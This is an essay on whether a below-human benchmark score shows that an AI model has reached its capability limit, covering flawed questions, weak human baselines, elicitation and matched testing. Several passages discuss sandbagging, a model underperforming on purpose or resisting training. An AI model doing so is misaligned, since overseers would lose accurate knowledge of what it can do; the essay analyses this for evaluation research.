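# Does a below-human score mean an AI model has reached the limit of its capabilities?

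## The inference and the terms it uses

Researchers find out what an AI model can do mostly by giving it benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often print a human score next to the model's so that readers can tell whether the number is high or low. How the model compares with people often varies within a test. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, may beat people on the easier questions and fall well behind them on the harder ones. Falling behind may mean that the model has reached the limit of what it can do, but the scores alone don't establish that.

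In a hypothetical example, a test has 500 questions, which its makers have sorted from easy to hard into five bands of 100. A group of people and one model answer all of them.

| Band | People (average) | Model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95 | 99 | +4 |
| 2 | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 3 | 75 | 90 | +15 |
| 4 | 65 | 50 | −15 |
| 5 (hardest) | 55 | 20 | −35 |

The model gets 356 questions right and the people average 375. These totals are close, but the model is 31 ahead over the first three bands and 50 behind over the last two. The human score drops by 10 from each band to the next, while the model's drops by 2, then 7, then 40, then 30.

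This pattern looks like a limit because the model does worse only when the questions get harder. Its score of 99 in the first band shows that it understands the task and can answer in the required format. People still get 55 of the hardest 100 questions right on average, so some people can find the answers. Chance is also unlikely to explain the deficits. If we treat the questions as independent trials and the human average as exact, the model's score of 50 out of 100 in band four has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, and the deficit there is three times as large. In band five the standard error is 4 points and the deficit is nearly nine times as large.

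### The hidden premises

Written out in full, the inference has one premise that the test supplies and five that the reader has to add:

1. The model scores below people on the harder questions.
2. The questions and the human scores are sound.
3. The people and the model sat the same test.
4. The model was given enough effort: a suitable prompt, enough computing time, the right tools, enough attempts.
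5. The model was trying.
6. "Harder" means the same thing for the model as for the people.

Therefore, the model has reached the limit of its capabilities.

Any of the added premises could be false without changing the figures in the table. If the answer key were wrong for 40 of the questions in band five, a solver who got every question right would score 60 there. The people might have had practice questions that the model didn't get. The model might have been underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Band five might contain many diagrams, which take the model far more effort than they take people.

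The premise about effort is especially open to doubt, because the pattern in the table could appear even if that premise were false. Suppose the model had to answer immediately, without writing out its working. This would hardly affect its accuracy on one-step questions but could greatly reduce it on twelve-step questions. The same restriction across all five bands could therefore lower scores almost entirely in the last two, so a score that falls with difficulty does not show that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

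The human scores also matter less to this argument than one might expect. A model's limit could be far above the human level, and a model that scores far below people could still be capable of much more than its score shows. The human scores do provide some evidence that the questions have findable answers, and they rank the questions roughly from easy to hard.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, mainly to image-recognition systems. Native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know how to conjugate the verb. They also lose their way in a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another,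 because their working memory fails. Their comprehension gets worse as the sentences get more complicated, just as the invented model's score does, even though they know how the clauses fit together. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

Psychologists who study infants and animals have had to tell these cases apart. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Firestone points out that poor control of the hands would explain this equally well, and that when infants only have to look, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Removing an obstacle can also help confirm a difference. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they lack the vocal tract for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language instead. Nim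 picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which made it safer to say that the capacity was absent. Firestone's rules for fair comparison between people and machines rest on the same reasoning.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define performance and competence without reference to knowledge, which avoids a dispute over what machines "know" that has little to do with test scores. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Every figure in the five-band table therefore measures performance, while the conclusion that a model has reached its limit is a claim about competence.

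Either can occur without the other. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who cheats and passes, and of another who knows the material but fails out of nerves. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen all of these vases before and memorised the labels. Language models do something similar when test questions turn up in their training data. They can also succeed by using shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, largely through crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its accuracy fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning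 in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a newer system with a better score may succeed on a wider range of cases without having mastered the whole family of problems. So the scores of 99, 97 and 90 in the table could overstate what the model can do, and the 50 and 20 could understate it.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to good scores and are slow to doubt bad ones. The two philosophers use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test of some competence always means the competence is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this assumption is wrong. Some tests use a story to check whether a model can keep track of a character's mistaken belief. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be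 unable to answer in the required format, yet still assign a higher probability to the right continuation of the story than to the wrong one.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single wrong answer as an observation and not yet a diagnosis, since ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer could explain it. The paper looks for a stable pattern across many similar questions. Eighty wrong answers in one band clearly form such a pattern and make a one-off glitch very unlikely. But all eighty came from the same set-up, so something in the test conditions could still have caused them all.

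### Three claims about a limit

"It has reached its limit" can mean at least three things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim is about the test set-up: this model, with this prompt, this much time and these tools, gets 20 of the hardest hundred. The table supports that directly. A stronger claim is about the model's *capability limit*, which should mean the hardest work a particular model can do when people have made a serious effort to draw it out. Researchers call that effort *elicitation*. The strongest claim is that no model built by a certain method will do better, including models that nobody has built yet.

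A model's test score, its best possible score and the limit of the method that produced it are different things. Let *s*(*m*, *c*) be the score of model *m* under conditions *c*, where *c* covers the prompt, the tools, the computing time and the number of attempts. The test gives one value of *s*, for one model under one set of conditions. The model's best possible score is the highest value of *s*(*m*, *c*) over all the conditions allowed, so it is at least as high as the observed score. A limit of the method would mean that this highest value stays low for every *m* the method could produce.

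The observed 20 is therefore a floor. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI that can carry out cyberattacks, describes a developer's own capability evaluations as lower bounds, because an outsider with better supporting software, more computing power or different hunches may get more out of the same model. But if the model had memorised some of its correct answers, the 20 would not be a reliable floor for new questions of the same kind.

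One also has to decide what counts as the model. Van Duijn and colleagues mention Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The models then played reasonably well, but that ability could be attributed either to the model alone or to the model plus the added steps. Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as the core function that takes a sequence of text fragments and scores each possible next fragment, and they treat everything else as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention, and that sufficiently elaborate additions are better regarded as making a new model. If a calculator raised the band-five score from 20 to 60, anyone making a claim about the model's limit would have to say whether the calculator was included.

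Published research often draws conclusions much broader than its tests support. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Among the papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. They argue that a capability claim without such details is really a claim about a testing configuration. They imagine a clinical study of a small, cheap model with no tools and no reasoning mode, which newspapers report as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". They did not rerun any of the studies, so their figures don't show how often a better test would have changed the result.

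Some experiments provide evidence about a method rather than a single model. Firestone describes one by Kim and colleagues, who trained nine convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network did no better than chance after a million. Kim and colleagues wrote of a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, the broader class in which information passes in only one direction. Firestone accepts that the networks really do differ from people, but limits the conclusion to the architectures tested and notes that changes to the design can get round the problem.

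### What "capable of" means

The word "capable" still needs a definition. Harding and Sharadin reject the crudest test of whether a model is capable of a task, which is to set the task once and see if the model succeeds. A program that picked words at random would eventually answer any question correctly, and a competent model may fail because of a bad prompt. The usual fix is to call a model capable if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. This deals with lucky guesses and bad prompts, but it still counts Kevin, who has memorised his vases, as capable.

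In debates about sandbagging, AI safety researchers have proposed two other definitions of capability. Under the first, a model is capable of a task if it would start doing the task after brief fine-tuning, meaning a little further training, on perhaps a thousand demonstrations. The demonstrations can be hypothetical, since for some tasks nobody knows how to produce them. Under the second, a model is capable of a task if it would do the task when it was actually trying, for instance because success would serve some goal of its own. Proponents of this second definition mean it for models that can sensibly be described as having goals and that might be able to resist training.

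On the training definition, a score of 20 in band five is not enough to tell whether a model is capable, because that depends on how it would score after training on a thousand worked solutions. The model was already capable if its score would rise to 80, but not if it would stay at 20. The number of solutions must be small because a very large training run might teach the model something new, and its later success would then be little evidence of what it could do before. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, and a thousand is a round number. The definition also risks circularity, because if a capability is whatever fine-tuning can bring out, then fine-tuning can bring out every capability by definition.

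Under the effort definition, the same score of 20 counts against the model only if it was trying, so a model that failed on purpose is still capable. The effort definition counts a model that tried and failed as incapable even if a short course of training would have fixed the failure, whereas the other definition counts that model as capable. The two definitions also disagree about a model that could do the task but holds back and successfully resists the training.

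Harding and Sharadin offer a version of the effort definition that does not depend on what, if anything, a model wants. They count an output as an attempt at the task if it changes when the relevant part of the question changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model that is really adding should give a new answer when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, and the same answer when the word "plus" replaces the sign. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and calculates the success rate among the rest. Suppose that 40 of the model's 100 answers in band five turn out not to be attempts, and that all 20 correct answers are among the other 60. The success rate is then one in three instead of one in five, which is still far from reliable. Harding and Sharadin would repeat the exercise under several sets of conditions and call the model incapable only if none of them produced reliable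 success. No evaluator can try every set of conditions, so how far a verdict of "incapable" can be trusted depends on how thorough the search was.

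## Checking the questions and the human scores

Inferring a capability limit from a below-human score assumes that the questions and the human scores are sound. A reader can check much of this without rerunning the model, by finding out how the test's makers verified the answers and which people took the test.

### Faulty questions

A question may omit a condition or allow two readings. Its answer key may list a wrong answer. The grader, usually a program that compares the model's answer with the key, may reject a correct answer. In all these cases, a solver can do the work properly and get no credit.

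FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, shows how common such faults can be. The research group Epoch AI runs it with funding from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can reason at length and run code before it submits an answer. Each answer earns one point or none. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which start at undergraduate level, and 50 much harder ones in Tier 4.

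Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random sample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Then, on 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review before it updated any scores. It released the corrected version on 12 June, having addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

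| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". The models kept roughly the same ranking, but all their scores rose.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 has a score on each version. The company's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 35.4% on the old Tier 4, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported about 75% on the new one. The correction probably explains most of this rise, but it can't explain all of it. A score of 35.4% matches 17 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch kept private, and the corrected version has 41 private problems. If the model solved the same 17 again and all 12 corrected problems, it would score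 29 out of 41, or 71%. The last few points must have come from something else, perhaps a higher effort setting or a luckier run.

The old version also seemed to show a ceiling. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that 20 of 48 Tier 4 problems had been solved by any model in any run. The other 28 were not necessarily beyond the models of the time, because 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems turned out to need correction or removal. If a perfect solver had lost a mark on each of those 19, it would have scored only 62%. On the corrected tier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Fable 5 was a newer and stronger model, so its score doesn't measure the effect of the audit, but it could hardly have scored that high on the old test.

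Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes smaller faults found earlier. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting correct solutions to one Tier 4 problem, including solutions from GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2. Another problem had a mistake in its statement. Epoch fixed the wording and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and two of them solved it. In a 48-problem test, each correct solution marked wrong lowers a model's score by about 2 percentage points.

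Connection errors can also be counted as wrong answers. When Epoch tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the service that delivers the model's answers kept failing on some questions. Epoch retried each of these questions at least ten times before marking it wrong. This affected 3% of the questions in Tiers 1 to 3 and 6% of those in Tier 4. Grok 4, from xAI, had such errors on 8 of the 48 Tier 4 questions in a run where it scored 2%.

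Scores can be uncertain even when experts grade the answers, because the experts have to decide how large a flaw to accept. Scientific American described a contest in which mathematicians spent two days grading AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, as journals do when they accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

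### Why faults can look like a limit

Faults are likely to be more common among harder questions, because their solutions tend to be longer and give the question writer more chances to make a mistake. If the writer has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, a five-step solution has about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-step solution about 39%. Fewer people can check the harder solutions, and those who can may not have enough time.

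The way test makers choose and sort questions can add to this. If they rank questions by how often solvers' answers match the key, a question with a wrong key will have a very low success rate and land in the hardest band, even if the mathematics is easy. Similarly, if they throw out every question that current models can answer, what remains includes both the questions that are too hard for the models and the ones that nobody could get right.

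The FrontierMath audit is good evidence that a test of very hard questions can contain many errors, but weak evidence that errors increase steadily with difficulty. Tier 4, the most difficult tier, had a slightly smaller share of faulty problems than the other three tiers combined. However, Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and under 2% of the rest, so the faults in Tier 4 may have been harder to repair.

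When errors in the answer key do increase from one band to the next, the scores look just like those of a model running out of ability. In the invented test with five bands of 100 questions, if the key were wrong for 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 of them, a solver who answered everything correctly would score 99, 98, 95, 80 and 60.

Faults also matter more as models improve. Let *e* be the share of faulty questions and *a* the share of sound questions that the model answers correctly, and assume that every fault costs the mark. The model then misses *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) of the test, and faulty questions make up this share of its misses:

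*e* / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

If 5% of the questions are faulty and models miss all of them, those questions account for about 10% of the misses by a model that solves half of the sound questions, and 51% of the misses by a model that solves 95% of the sound questions. About half of the stronger model's apparent failures would then come from faulty questions, even though the same error rate hardly affected the weaker model's result.

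*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from physics specialists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the team checked with the specialists, the team found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In every such case, the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Each error would have lowered the model's score by 2 percentage points. The team also found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, and changed the answer key to also accept the conventions the models had used.

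No human took the TheoPhysEval test. But someone who treated the specialists' solutions as a human score of 100% would have rated the model below human level on exactly the questions the specialists got wrong.

The one remaining failure is also hard to interpret. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, but the solution depends partly on wordplay with the terms in the question. No system solved it. Other failures were real mistakes. On a problem set in four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. So even when a corrected answer key shows that one model was right, another may still have made a real mistake.

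Rechecking only the answers marked wrong finds questions where an error in the answer key lowered the model's score, but misses those where the model made the same error as the key. A fairer audit would also recheck some of the answers marked right.

Faulty questions are a better explanation for a falling score than for a score below the human one. If people and the model answer the same questions and nobody gets the faulty ones right, both scores shrink in the same proportion. Suppose the model can solve 90% of the sound questions in a band and people can solve 70%. If 40% of the band is faulty, the model would score 54% and people 42%, so the model would still be ahead. This is also why FrontierMath's rankings could hold despite such a large correction.

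Faulty questions can explain a model's below-human score only if they lower its score more than they lower the human score. This could happen if people were better at guessing what an ambiguous question meant, or if they could ask the organisers. It could also happen if the test makers kept only questions for which some of their human testers had given the answer marked as correct. Explaining the model's deficit therefore requires checking how the human score was obtained.

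### Which human score

In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to see how well people do on FrontierMath. About forty people, roughly half exceptional undergraduates and half specialists with graduate training, competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 questions. Participants could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150. Epoch compared the teams with o4-mini, then a leading OpenAI model, at its medium effort setting.

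The model solved five questions, or 22%. The teams averaged 19%, and the eight of them together solved 35%, counting a question as solved if at least one team got it. The model was therefore above the human score or below it depending on which score one chose:

| Human score | People | o4-mini | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest team | 13% | 22% | +9 |
| Average team | 19% | 22% | +3 |
| Best team | 26% | 22% | −4 |
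| All teams pooled | 35% | 22% | −13 |
| Average team, reweighted | 30% | 37% | +7 |
| All teams pooled, reweighted | 52% | 37% | −15 |

The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. Sixteen of the questions came from four advanced fields, and no team had specialists in all four. The pooled score overstates it, because it gives people up to eight attempts at each question and the model only one. Epoch thought the fair figure for these questions was between the two, at around 20% to 30%, a range that includes the model's 22%.

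The pooled score still shows that at least eight of the 23 questions had answers that people could find in an afternoon. The other fifteen are less certain, because the competition used questions from FrontierMath before it was corrected. If faults were as common among the 23 questions as in the whole of FrontierMath, about ten were faulty, and every team may have failed some of the fifteen for that reason.

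The last two rows of the table come from Epoch's attempt to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark. In the competition, 70% of the questions were from Tier 3, compared with 40% in the full set of Tiers 1 to 3, so Epoch calculated a score for each tier and weighted the tiers to match the full set. That raised the human figures to 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, although it had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch suspected that the competition's easier questions were unusually easy for their tiers. There were also few of them, with only three from Tier 2. That tier counts for 40% of the reweighted score, so one more or one fewer correct answer there changes the total by 13 points.

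The model's actual score of 19% is 11 points below the reweighted human average of 30%, while its reweighted score of 37% is 7 points above it. Neither gap means much with so few questions. Even before reweighting, a score of 22% on 23 questions has a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 23), or about 9 points, and the model led the average team by less than one question.

The competition's rules probably affected the human scores as well. Teams earned two points for solving an advanced question and one point for a general question, plus a bonus for each field in which they solved at least one. This gave teams that wanted the prize a reason to work across fields, even if they could have solved more questions by concentrating on one. Epoch also expected that people would have done substantially better with more time.

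### From 100% to about 53%

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The public leaderboard listed human scores of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98% on the earlier ARC-AGI-1, which made the new puzzles look slightly easier for people.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online forum post, explains that the two numbers measure different things. The 98% was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks of the older test. The 100% means that for every task in the newer test, at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 tasks that the leaderboard uses for models.

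The testers' own results suggest that a typical person would score much lower than the leaderboard's human figure. On average, 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks, which is a success rate of 53% if nine people attempted each task, or 48% if ten did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is 47 points below the leaderboard's human figure but about level with this estimate.

Two higher human averages have also been published. The ARC-AGI-2 technical report gives 75%, which seems to come mainly from the easier public training tasks, and the ARC website gives 60% without making clear which tasks that figure covers. Anyone comparing a model with "the human average" needs to check whether the people and the model worked on the same set of tasks.

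The rule that two people must solve a task can also let through puzzles that most people can't solve. Suppose only one person in nine could solve a certain puzzle. If nine people try it, the chance that two or more succeed is 1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or about 26%. About a quarter of such puzzles would therefore pass and count towards the 100%. The makers had more than 300 tasks that fewer than two people solved, so others probably only just passed.

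People may be able to score higher than 53%. The 407 testers came from a range of professions and worked in a conference room for $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They had 90 minutes in all and could move on whenever they liked. According to the post, the best way to earn money was to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones. Some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer, so even a careful solver could fail to give the expected one.

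### Nine people

SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about physical situations, social situations and trick wordings. Its makers designed them so that people with a high-school education would do better than language models. The human score of 83.7% comes from nine participants. The makers used to claim on their website that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since crossed that claim out.

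To know whether the 1.8-point gap could be due to chance, we would need to know how much the nine people's scores varied. If *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, the standard error of their average is *s*/√9, or *s*/3. For a sample of nine, a 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors on either side.

| Standard deviation between people | 95% margin | Range for the human average |
|---|---|---|
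| 5 points | ±3.8 | 80% to 88% |
| 10 points | ±7.7 | 76% to 91% |
| 15 points | ±11.5 | 72% to 95% |

These standard deviations are guesses, but even the smallest gives a margin twice as large as the 1.8-point gap. The gap would fall outside the margin only if the standard deviation were below about 2.3 points, which would be unusually little variation among nine people answering trick questions. The margin also accounts only for chance in which nine people were drawn from a larger group. If they were friends of the test's makers, or unusually fond of puzzles, the average could be wrong by more than the margin.

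### Inflated human standards

In 2013, the philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced the term *anthropofabulation* (from "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation") in work on animal cognition. It means judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of our own. Researchers would deny that an animal had some ability because it relied on simple cues, without checking whether people in the same situation relied on simple cues too.

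Treating 100% as the human score on ARC-AGI-2 is a numerical version of this mistake. That figure combines the successes of hundreds of people and leaves out their failures, while the model's score includes all of its failures. We can easily make the same mistake informally, because a puzzle looks obvious once we have seen the answer and we may assume that anyone would have solved it. Testing people under the same rules as the model is a good safeguard, since it records their careless slips too.

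Someone deciding whether a model can replace a specialist should compare it with specialists, even if most people would score zero. But it is a mistake to call the specialists' score, or the pooled score of a crowd, "human level" without saying which humans it refers to.

### Anchoring questions to the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to replace the various groups of test-takers with one reference group, everyone alive. They would rate a question by the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and turn that share into a difficulty level:

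*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question, and one in a thousand can answer a level 3 question. A model that scored below a group of physicists on level 3 questions could still be far above most people, and its reported score would show this.

No one has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers estimate *p*. They took questions from five sources with published human results, including PISA and TIMSS (international school tests) and ICAR (a public collection of reasoning tests). For each question, they told a language model which people had taken the test and how many had succeeded, then asked it to predict the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling and language.

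To check the method, the researchers gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked for the success rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the language models helped. On TIMSS, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. Measured by correlation, the adjustment made the estimates worse on TIMSS, which has the greater variety of countries and is therefore more like the whole world.

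The gap between difficulty levels also differed from one ability to another. The researchers started from existing scales on which each extra level was supposed to cut the share of people who succeed by a factor of ten. They estimated that the factor was about 32 for questions whose main difficulty was the volume of material, about 5 for knowledge questions, and close to 1 for comprehension, where questions rated as harder were barely harder for people. A model at level 3 in two abilities may therefore rank much higher among people in one than in the other.

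The proposal is at an early stage, and nobody has been able to check its world-population estimates directly. Its main benefit for now is that it makes the choice of reference group explicit.

### What to check and report

Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found the same weaknesses in many human baselines: small or convenient samples, people and models answering different questions, and no margin of error. Someone with a below-human score can look for these and for faulty questions together:

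- **Version:** which version of the test produced the score, and whether its makers have corrected it since.
- **Error rate by band:** how many questions in each difficulty band turn out to be faulty when independent experts solve a sample, including some that the model apparently got right.
- **Unsolved questions:** how many questions no person and no model has ever answered correctly. These need checking first.
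- **Lost answers:** how many of the model's misses were failed connections or answers that the grader could not read.
- **The people:** how many took part, how the organisers found them, what they knew, and what time, tools and pay they had.
- **The kind of score:** whether the human figure is an average, a best individual or team, or a pooled result, with the spread between people. If more than one is available, report them all.
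- **Same questions:** whether the people and the model answered the same set, and whether anyone reweighted the results.
- **Margin of error:** how uncertain the human and model scores are in the hardest band, where the number of questions is often small.

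## Testing the model and the people under matched conditions

Even with sound questions and a carefully measured human score, a test can give people and the model different tasks. For example, the people may get practice questions and feedback while the model gets one line of instructions. Firestone calls a comparison *species-fair* if it accounts for the obstacles each side faces, so that neither score depends on them.

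A failure can disappear or persist under matched conditions, as the infants and the chimpanzee Nim from the first section show. The infants stopped failing once the test no longer relied on their hands. Nim's failure persisted after the switch from speech to signs, and his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience.

### Firestone's rules

Firestone draws three rules from research on image recognition, one of which is to give machines human limitations. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person sees the picture on a screen and through an imperfect eye. A change to a photograph that people can't see may lead a network to label an orange as a power drill. Some researchers took such errors as evidence that people and machines process images in completely different ways, but some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display.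 Elsayed and colleagues put a simulated retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also took it for a dog.

Researchers can also do the reverse and give people the machine's limitations. Networks confidently label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person might describe the same image as bars on a swirling background, but the network can only pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. The limited list of answers explains some of the network's strange behaviour, although the people didn't necessarily see a crossword puzzle.

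Identical conditions are sometimes unfair, and the tester has to fit the task to each side. Ullman and colleagues showed people and networks smaller and smaller pieces of photographs, which they had selected by testing people. People's accuracy fell sharply at a certain size while the networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way from networks. When Funke and colleagues selected the pieces by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy also fell sharply. The networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but this difference is smaller than the one Ullman and colleagues had proposed.

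Which rule to use depends on what the tester wants to know. Taking away people's practice questions would make their score easier to compare with the model's, but it wouldn't change the model's score. To find the limit of the model's capabilities, a tester has to change the conditions under which the model is tested.

### Auxiliary demands and interference

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires that is not part of the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, use an arithmetic test to show how this differs from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading without changing the arithmetic.

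Millière and Rathkopf require that the demand lower the score and be conceptually independent of the ability in question. The same demand can hinder one test-taker but not another. For example, someone who can point at the page can easily keep track of a position in a list, but a language model without tools may lose count.

They also describe *mechanistic interference*, in which a model has learned a method that works but another process interferes with it. A bilingual child may fail a vocabulary test because the word from the other language comes to mind first. The clearest evidence comes from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorised the sums in its training data and also developed a general method, but it got new sums wrong until the memorised answers faded and stopped interfering.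 Until then, it would have failed a test of an ability it already had. The researchers knew this from examining the network's internal workings, which a test score doesn't reveal. Modular addition is a very simple task, though, so we can't infer from this experiment how often large language models fail for this reason.

The remaining kind of obstacle on Millière and Rathkopf's list is too little computation, which the next section takes up.

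### Can this excuse any failure?

A sceptic may object that, on this view, no failure would ever count as evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the model fails, its defenders can blame the wording. If new wording doesn't help, they can blame the answer format, and then something else.

Researchers can test each excuse for a low score by identifying the task demand supposedly responsible, removing it, and seeing whether the score changes. If the score rises, the demand caused at least part of the failure. If it doesn't, the demand doesn't explain the failure, and a real limit becomes more likely, as it did with Nim.

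In the invented test from the first section, the model got 20 of the hardest 100 questions right and people averaged 55. Suppose 50 of those questions contain diagrams, and the model solved 2 of them and 18 of the others. The testers suspect that it has trouble reading diagrams, so they replace each one with a written description. The model now solves 17 of the 50, and its total rises to 35. Trouble reading diagrams had lowered its score by about 15 marks. But it is still 20 marks behind people's average, and diagrams can't explain the 32 questions it missed that had none.

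The new descriptions could also have given something away, such as the fact that two lines are parallel. The testers can check this by giving the descriptions to people as well. If people's scores rise just as much, the rewriting probably made the questions easier. Similarly, a calculator is a fair way to remove arithmetic from a physics test, but in an arithmetic test it would do the work being tested. The testers should also keep the same model and change one thing at a time, or they won't know what caused the improvement. Published disputes about language models vary widely in how well they meet these standards.

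### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and Vergallito, 2020) compared people with a recurrent network, an older type of language model that takes in text one word at a time. People also made errors on such sentences, but when several words separated the inner subject from its verb, they stayed above chance while the network fell below it.

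Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, then tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early model with the transformer design that most language models now use. They ran no new experiment on people. For each sentence, they checked whether the model gave the correct form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With those words, they did worse than chance on one arrangement of nouns, in which the man was singular but the keys and the cabinets were plural. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so something was drawing the models towards the wrong form, "hold", probably the plural nouns on either side.

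The models went from near-perfect scores to failure when the sentences became slightly harder, while people could still handle them. But the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen pointed this out and repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt. Millière and Rathkopf report that language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

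This passes the test well because Lampinen identified the extra demand on the model, having to work out the task without guidance, and showed that removing it changed the result. A handful of examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar from nothing, and the people had received more help than that. But the result applies only to the models Lampinen tested, and GPT-2 might still have failed with examples in its prompt.

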